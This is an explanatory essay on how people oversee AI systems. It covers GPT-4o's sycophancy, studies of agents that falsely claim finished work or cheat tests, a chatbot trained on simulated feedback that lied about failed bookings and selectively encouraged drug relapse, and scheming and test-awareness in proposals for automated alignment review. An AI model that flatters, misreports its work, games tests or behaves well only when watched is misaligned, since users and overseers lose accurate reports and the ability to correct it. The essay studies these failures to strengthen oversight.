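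The trial with users was a poor check because OpenAI judged the model partly by thumbs-up ratings, which had also been part of its training. If users reward flattery, a flattering model scores higher in both training and the trial.

Choosing among versions by user preference probably made this worse. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that engineers made many versions of the update and tested a handful on users. OpenAI released the version that users preferred and came back to most, known internally as HH. User approval had therefore influenced the training, the choice among versions and the decision to release.

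### Noticing a fault and stopping it

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning than OpenAI does. OpenAI wrote that no one had explicitly flagged sycophancy during its hands-on testing. But three employees told the newspaper that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a channel to discuss it. The team may have raised the problem outside the formal review. In both accounts, people whose job was to judge the model noticed something wrong before release, and the company overruled them.

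The open-source maintainer who faced a malicious contribution could keep it out by doing nothing, whereas OpenAI's testers could only advise the company. If testers notice 80% of harmful updates and the company acts on half of their warnings, 40% of harmful updates are stopped. Better testers could raise this to 50% at most, while acting on every warning would raise it to 80%.

Acting on every warning has drawbacks too. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, so their false alarm rate is unknown. A vague feeling is also hard to weigh against a measured preference among users. But delaying a change of tone for a week to investigate would have been a minor setback for OpenAI compared with releasing a harmful update to a service with 500 million weekly users.

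OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative and trials with users look good. These changes give testers' warnings more weight, though the company still decides whether to act on them.

Users provided a second check after release when many complained immediately, and within three days OpenAI had begun to restore the previous version, from March. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version was also sycophantic, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged at the time. The complaints led OpenAI to remove the most obvious flattery, while a milder form remained for months.

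### Why users are easier to please than paid raters

Chandna and colleagues stress that paid raters and users give different kinds of feedback. A paid rater usually judges an answer to somebody else's question, whereas a user judges an answer to their own and may share the mistake that the answer should correct. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that a model becomes more sycophantic if the people who write the prompts also rate the answers, but they haven't tested this.

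A model also has more information about a user than about a paid rater. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that a model normally has no information about its rater, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. But a user's messages may reveal that the user is easily persuaded.

Researchers have shown that training a model for user approval can teach it to mislead. They trained small models on feedback from simulated users. In one task, a chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Users gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings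 but learned to talk users out of travelling.

In another task, users asked a chatbot for support with harmful wishes, such as returning to drug use. Only 2% of them rewarded encouragement, and their messages contained clues that identified them. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and to give everyone else sensible advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't change, presumably because the test questions lacked those clues. An average over all users would also hide most of the harm.

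These users were language models, and the researchers designed the tasks so that harmful answers would earn good ratings. The study shows what such feedback can teach a model, but it didn't measure how often real users give it. Paid raters also have weaknesses, but a company can train them, give them more time and pay them for accuracy, as Wen and colleagues did.

### Flattery in newer models

Newer models still flatter people. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chatbots in September 2026. All of them gave more considerations for the user's position than against it, and on average all of them agreed with users and flattered them. The first few language models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but sycophancy has shown no significant trend since 2024 (it fell by 0.24 percentage points a year, well within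 chance). Some of this agreement may be deserved, since users are often right.

Companies can reduce flattery when they try. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Stanford psychiatrists who compared the two models found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. But some users complained that it was cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and OpenAI set a goal of increasing daily use by 5%. A company that depends on users' approval has a commercial reason to undo such improvements.

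Ratings may not be the main source of sycophancy, however. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models at each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. After the stage in which they learned to imitate example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after training on preferences. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest later rise came in one model's final stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check. During that stage, that model's rate of agreeing with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%.

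This is compatible with the mechanism Shapira and colleagues describe. If reward models score agreement higher on some questions and correction higher on others, preference training can raise or lower the average level of flattery. Human approval might also influence a model before preference training, because developers often train models to imitate answers from existing models, which may have learned to flatter from ratings. The result may not extend to a commercial model trained on millions of users' thumbs-up ratings, as GPT-4o was, but it suggests that better raters alone wouldn't remove flattery.

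### False claims of finished work

A false claim that a task is complete can do more damage than flattery, because the reader may rely on it instead of checking. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 current models by asking them to review sets of files, such as the code of a payments service. The tasks were feasible, and every set fitted within the model's memory. The researchers checked each agent's action log to see which files it had opened, and counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

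Agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed a full review in its final report or didn't mention the missed files.

| Model | Runs that covered every file | Incomplete runs with a false claim of full review | Incomplete runs that left the gap unmentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59.0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 73.6% | 1.9% |
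| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 57.6% | 37.3% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 9.8% | 65.9% |

Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim, but it usually let readers assume it had finished. Counting only explicit falsehoods would make it look like the most honest of the four models, even though Opus 5 admitted its gaps far more often.

Across all 12 models, agents covered every file in 366 runs. In another 622 runs, they did not cover every file and gave no warning of this. If the complete runs also gave no warning, a report without one had only a 37% chance of coming from an agent that had looked at everything. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects planted by the researchers about 1.8 times as often as agents that covered every file.

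*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found a similar tendency, with 69.3% of the false claims it classified overstating the agent's success. One agent passed 225 tests and reported that it was done, but it had uploaded its changes somewhere that the proposed code change didn't use. A user who saw the passing tests would have had little reason to look further.

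Neither result shows that human approval caused the false claims. Smyth and colleagues cite research suggesting that reinforcement learning makes models more sensitive to what they predict graders will reward, but they didn't vary the training themselves. A human or automatic grader given only the final report would reward a confident false claim. Smyth and colleagues also tested too few older models to show whether newer training has reduced the problem.

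Users don't have to wait for better training to detect this kind of false claim. Smyth and colleagues calculated each agent's coverage from its record of actions, without asking a person or a model to judge it. A company could do the same and attach to every report a list of the files the agent never opened.

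## Human review of safety research written by AI

A program can list the files an agent never opened, but it can't determine whether a set of experiments shows that a new AI model is safe. A leading proposal for controlling very capable AI is to have AI agents do most of the research on making their successors safe, while people review the results. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that this could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if no agent intends sabotage. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, which ran the test in which Mythos 5 attacked an open-source project.

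### How the plan would work

In the version that Bowkis and colleagues describe, developers start with an agent that can write code, run experiments and design tests. They confirm that it isn't scheming, meaning that it doesn't covertly and strategically pursue a hidden objective. This Agent 0 helps human researchers study its successor, Agent 1, and together they produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates

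P(Agent 1 is not scheming | evidence)

If the estimate is good enough, the company deploys Agent 1, which then helps to assess Agent 2, and so on. The hope is that each new agent is only slightly more capable than the last, so the existing agent can always do the research its successor requires.

People do less of the research at each step. At first they choose the questions and combine the evidence into an assessment. Later, AI agents invent the methods, choose what to measure and draft the assessment. The human researchers are then like a funding body that reads what its grant holders send back.

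Bowkis and colleagues are concerned that honest agents and diligent reviewers could produce a safety assessment that looks sound but is wrong. The company would then deploy a dangerous agent and use it to assess the next one. They set aside the possibility that an agent that was already scheming could sabotage the work. They also set aside the possibility that nobody finds a way to make the next agent safe, in which case the researchers would at least know that they had failed.

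### Tasks that people misjudge

Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if it has clear criteria for success and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp tasks. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check. For example, people can recognise a picture of a bus, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it one.

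The difficult tasks are those on which human judgement is systematically flawed, which Bowkis and colleagues call "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". On these tasks, hiring more reviewers and taking a vote doesn't correct a mistake that most of them share.

Safety research depends on at least two such tasks. One is deciding what a test result means. Researchers can't release a powerful AI into a dangerous situation to see whether it misbehaves, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models trained to have a flaw. Someone then has to judge how much the substitute reveals about the real model. The other task is combining many uncertain results into one estimate when those results depend on one another.

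Even work that looks clear-cut involves such judgements. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, what situations to create and how to interpret what the model did. A reviewer who checks only that the code runs correctly approves those decisions without examining them.

Human scientists misjudge things too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and the idea was abandoned only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Later work corrected this error, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety researchers can't count on that, because a company that trusts a wrong assessment may deploy a dangerous AI before anyone finds the mistake.

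This argument is strongest for a first failure that nobody can undo. Developers do correct less serious errors. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, and Anthropic's later models attacked outsiders far less often than Mythos 5 in replays and simulations. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because they often state their intentions in their reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. But they doubt that methods tested on such models will still work on models more capable than people.

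### Five reasons errors may stay hidden

Agents trained on human feedback learn to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones that reviewers miss. For example, an untrained agent's paper might contain eight obvious errors, which reviewers catch, and two subtle ones, which they miss. If training removes only the obvious errors, the reviewers' catch rate falls from 80% to zero, but the published paper still has two errors, as it did before. This does harm if the company takes a clean review to mean that nothing is wrong, or if training also adds subtle errors, as it seems to have done in the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues.

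Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming under the file name "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested can read it. A person would be unlikely to reveal the test this way, so a reviewer might not think to check for it. Once noticed, the problem is easy to fix and to check for automatically. But models can pick up much subtler clues, such as who wrote a text, that a reviewer may not know exist.

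Agents' work is also likely to be more correlated than the work of separate human teams. Copies of one model share their training and therefore many of their blind spots, reviewers share biases, and whole bodies of research can share an assumption. Three checks that each miss 10% of faults will together miss 0.1% if they are independent (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), but still 10% if they share every blind spot. In the table below, each check misses 10% throughout, while the share of faults that no check can detect varies.

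| Faults invisible to every check | Missed by three checks | Missed by ten checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | Almost none |
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

Even a 1% shared blind spot makes three checks about ten times worse than they would be if they were independent, and adding seven more checks hardly helps. The overlap between Anthropic's testers and its classifier was a mild case of this problem.

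Correlated evidence can make an assessment far too confident even if every paper behind it is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of how agents behave. With invented numbers, suppose researchers start by thinking there is a 1 in 5 chance that the agent is scheming, and a reassuring result is three times as likely from a safe agent as from a scheming one. Ten independent results would reduce that chance to about 1 in 236,000. If the shared theory means that the ten results amount to only one piece of evidence, the chance is still 1 in 13. A reviewer who read each paper separately would miss this problem because no single paper contains an error.

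The quantity of research makes this worse. Agents can write papers faster than people can read them, which pressures reviewers to hurry. A larger body of evidence also has more hidden connections. An agent could pick out the few most important papers, but then the reviewers have to trust its choice. Volume also contributed to the gap in Anthropic's first search for break-ins. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company relied on an AI agent because it had so many transcripts to search and wanted to disclose incidents quickly.

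Finally, people might not be able to follow a future safety argument. It could use concepts that no human has, or rules of thumb that an AI derived from enormous amounts of data. Reviewers could reject anything they don't understand, much as the open-source maintainer could decline to merge the code. That would be safe, but they would also reject any correct solution that was too difficult for people, and a company with less cautious competitors might not stick to this policy.

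These five reasons are plausible, but Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how much any of them matters. They cite evidence that current models cut corners on hard tasks. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. People caught those cases, so the figures provide little evidence about errors that people miss. The paper proposes a better test, in which one team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help.

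### What a machine-checked proof leaves to people

In mathematics, people can already rely on AI work that they haven't read in full. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, in which the solver must set variables to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. It held that, in the worst case, the time needed to solve the puzzle grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI published its proof along with a version in Lean, a formal language for mathematics.

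Lean's kernel, a small program that many people have examined, checks that every step of an AI's Lean proof follows from the ones before. The length of the proof and the persuasiveness of the AI don't affect this check. But the kernel can't check whether the theorem is the one people care about. Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that people still have to check what the formal statement says, the definitions it uses, and whether the proof assumes anything extra.

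Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, checked the Lean statement the day after the announcement. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, he found that it correctly expresses the intended result, but with a weaker bound on the running time than the paper's main theorem. The weaker bound still refutes the hypothesis. He also calculated that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Someone who knew only that the proof was correct might have wrongly expected it to make software faster.

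This division of labour gives people a task they can do well, because the statement is much shorter than the proof and doesn't get longer when the AI finds a more complicated argument. Training an AI to produce proofs that the kernel accepts doesn't make false theorems more likely to pass, unless the AI finds a bug in the kernel.

Nobody can write "this model is safe" as a statement in Lean. The model is a precise mathematical object made of known numbers, but the statement would also need an exact definition of harm and a description of every situation the model might face, including the people in it. Whether a command does harm can also depend on what the user meant, which isn't recorded in the model's numbers or in the command. Engineers can prove narrower claims, such as that a particular program never opens a network connection. Such a proof would strengthen a barrier around the model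 but wouldn't show what the model would do if the barrier failed.

Companies' safety claims are much less precise than a theorem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly verify or falsify. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests.

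### Human decisions in AI-run social science

Research without formal proofs can still benefit from human review. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had AI agents carry out complete social science studies, from choosing a question to drafting a paper. The studies used four datasets, including a well-known British health database and population registers from Qing-dynasty China. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

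In one arrangement, the agents did everything themselves. In the other, fixed code handled the data and statistics, and a person had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and publication. The first two approvals had to come before the person saw the final results, so an attractive finding couldn't sway them. Three experts who didn't know which arrangement had produced a study then judged whether it had a critical flaw.

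Of the 100 studies the agents did alone, 72 had a critical failure, compared with 16 of the 100 done with fixed code and human approval. The gap was widest for the Qing-dynasty registers (88% against 16%), which Claude had probably seen least about in training. But this comparison combines the effects of the people and the code. Zhu and colleagues ran 80 further studies on two of the datasets to separate them:

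| | With human approval | Without human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code for data and statistics | 20% failed | 35% failed |
| AI-written code | 45% failed | 70% failed |

With human approval, the failure rate was 15 percentage points lower in studies with fixed code and 25 points lower in studies without it. Each group had only 20 studies, so either difference could be due to chance. The evidence that human approval itself helps is therefore much weaker than the evidence for the headline result.

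Zhu and colleagues counted a flawed study as a success if a person refused to publish it, because the flaw went no further. That is reasonable for a safety check, but a reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect record. The definition allows a rough estimate of how often people caught flawed studies. With fixed code and human approval, 35 of the 100 studies failed the experts' standard for establishing cause and effect, but only 16 counted as failures of any kind. If the difference is due to people refusing to publish, they stopped at least 19 of the 35, or 54%.

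In one of those refusals, the agents wanted to find out whether a rural health insurance scheme in China had reduced inflammation, by comparing rural residents with urban ones. This comparison works only if the two groups had similar trends before the scheme began, and a standard statistical test showed that they didn't. The AI reviewers at first played this down and suggested repairs, but after several rounds they treated it as a serious defect, and the person in charge declined to publish. Like the student who ran the suspicious code, this person had evidence that didn't depend on the AI's account of its own work.

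The experiment by Zhu and colleagues addresses a different problem from the one Bowkis and colleagues raise. Economists have established tests for whether a comparison is fair, but safety researchers have no equivalent for whether a model is scheming. Zhu and colleagues also used experts to decide which studies had failed. A study with an error that experts systematically miss would count as a success in both arrangements, so the experiment can't measure the kind of error that most worries Bowkis and colleagues. It does show that an organisation can prevent many ordinary errors by deciding in advance what people must approve and by not letting the AI do the calculations.

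### Debate and other help for reviewers

Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people judge AI work they couldn't judge unaided. The simplest are better training for reviewers, displays that highlight important decisions, and structured discussion among experts. Bowkis and colleagues expect these to help but not enough, because human judgement has limits that better procedures can't remove.

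In debate, a more ambitious method, two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. If one makes a false claim, the other has a reason to point to the exact step where the argument goes wrong, so the judge needs to assess only that step.

Debate has helped human judges answer reading questions. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues asked people to judge answers about a story they hadn't read. Human debaters who had read the story argued over the answers and quoted from it. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters. Their human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who answered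 without a debate.

People may judge an AI's answers better when an opponent argues against them. In the study by Shi and colleagues, a single AI offered answers unopposed, and people who had its help did worse than unaided people on the questions it got wrong. But the experiments with an opponent used different questions, so comparing them with this study doesn't isolate the opponent's effect.

When a debate is about a story, the text contains the answer, and a quotation from it is either accurate or not. Safety assessments lack both advantages. A debate about safety might come down to how much an experiment on a small, deliberately flawed model reveals about a large one, and experts may disagree about that even after hearing both sides. Debate can still help if this smaller question is easier than the original, which Bowkis and colleagues regard as an open question.

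They also see a problem with recombining the pieces. Debate was designed for deductive arguments, in which one false step defeats the conclusion. A safety assessment combines many probabilities that depend on one another, and no existing method does this satisfactorily. A judge could be right about all ten papers in the earlier example and still not notice that they all rely on the same theory.

As one remedy, Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. Another agent would read only those studies and try to predict the conclusions of the rest, and its success would show how much the condensed version had preserved. People would have less to read and fewer connections to work out. But if the original papers shared a mistake, a faithful summary would repeat it.

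### Training on tasks that people can check

Developers could also train agents on tasks with clear answers and hope that the skill carries over to tasks without them. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then use that skill to design new ones. But the training can be no better than those tests. If a test gave misleading results, an agent that learned to predict them would have learned what causes the test's errors.

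Some learning does carry over. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained a strong model on answers from a much weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. The strong model consistently did better than its teacher. Burns and colleagues measured this with the share of the performance gap it recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (strong model's best score − teacher's score)

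If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 80%, and the same strong model scores 90% when trained on correct answers, the student has recovered two-thirds of the gap between 60% and 90%. With the best method, GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks when taught by a GPT-2-level model.

However, the researchers needed the correct answers to calculate this share, and nobody has the correct answer to whether a new model is scheming. Bowkis and colleagues argue that current models could have learned to write well from ordinary feedback, because people can judge writing fairly reliably. The models' good writing therefore doesn't necessarily show that skill spreads to fuzzy tasks in general.

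Researchers could test such methods on questions whose answers are known, but not to the reviewer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having non-experts review work that an expert can grade, or giving agents research questions that scientists settled after the agents' training data ended. Good results would justify more confidence in a method, though developers would still have to assume that it works equally well on questions nobody has settled.

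### METR's review of a real assessment

People have already reviewed a similar safety assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long and concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models is low. The previous report put this risk at "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

One of the report's numbered claims rates as "very unlikely" any severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally and is unknown to Anthropic. Four supporting claims draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way Anthropic trained these particular models, and its tests of their alignment. The wording is "unlikely" in two of them and only "somewhat unlikely" in the other two. The conclusion is therefore stronger than any claim supporting it, which makes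 sense only if those claims are at least partly independent. Several of them could be weakened at once if a model had learned to behave well whenever it suspected a test.

Anthropic's report also includes Claude's review of this assessment. Claude might spot a gap in the argument that people had missed, but it is a poor independent check on whether Claude models share a hidden flaw.

On 20 October, METR published an outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.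 Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR has since received much wider access to the company's internal systems than the October reviewers had.

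Wider access hasn't made the evidence easy to interpret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It reports that much of the non-public evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Human experts were therefore already struggling with the task at which Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers of AI research to fail. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so other researchers can't fully check METR's reasoning.

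A companion review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also agreed that catastrophic risk was low. But METR disagreed with Anthropic about whether the July models had crossed the early warning threshold that Anthropic set for this risk. From much the same evidence, METR thought it plausible that they already had.

METR (2026) had raised a related doubt in March, in its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement with Anthropic was about how sensitive the company's alignment tests were, since a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

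The reason for a low risk rating determines how long it remains valid. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a severe hidden flaw, and a 1% chance that a model with such a flaw could cause a catastrophe. The overall risk is 0.1%. If the next model is more capable and the chance that a flawed model could cause a catastrophe rises to 30%, the overall risk becomes 3%, even if Anthropic's training is just as good. To keep the risk at 0.1%, Anthropic would have to show that the chance of a hidden flaw had fallen from 10% to about 0.3%, but METR trusts Anthropic's alignment tests less than any other part of the evidence.

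This also affects ordinary human checks that rely on training to make a model stop and ask, or report honestly what it did. METR's agreement that the risk was low doesn't confirm that the training worked, because a model with bad habits could be incapable of causing a catastrophe and still send a false tip to the police.
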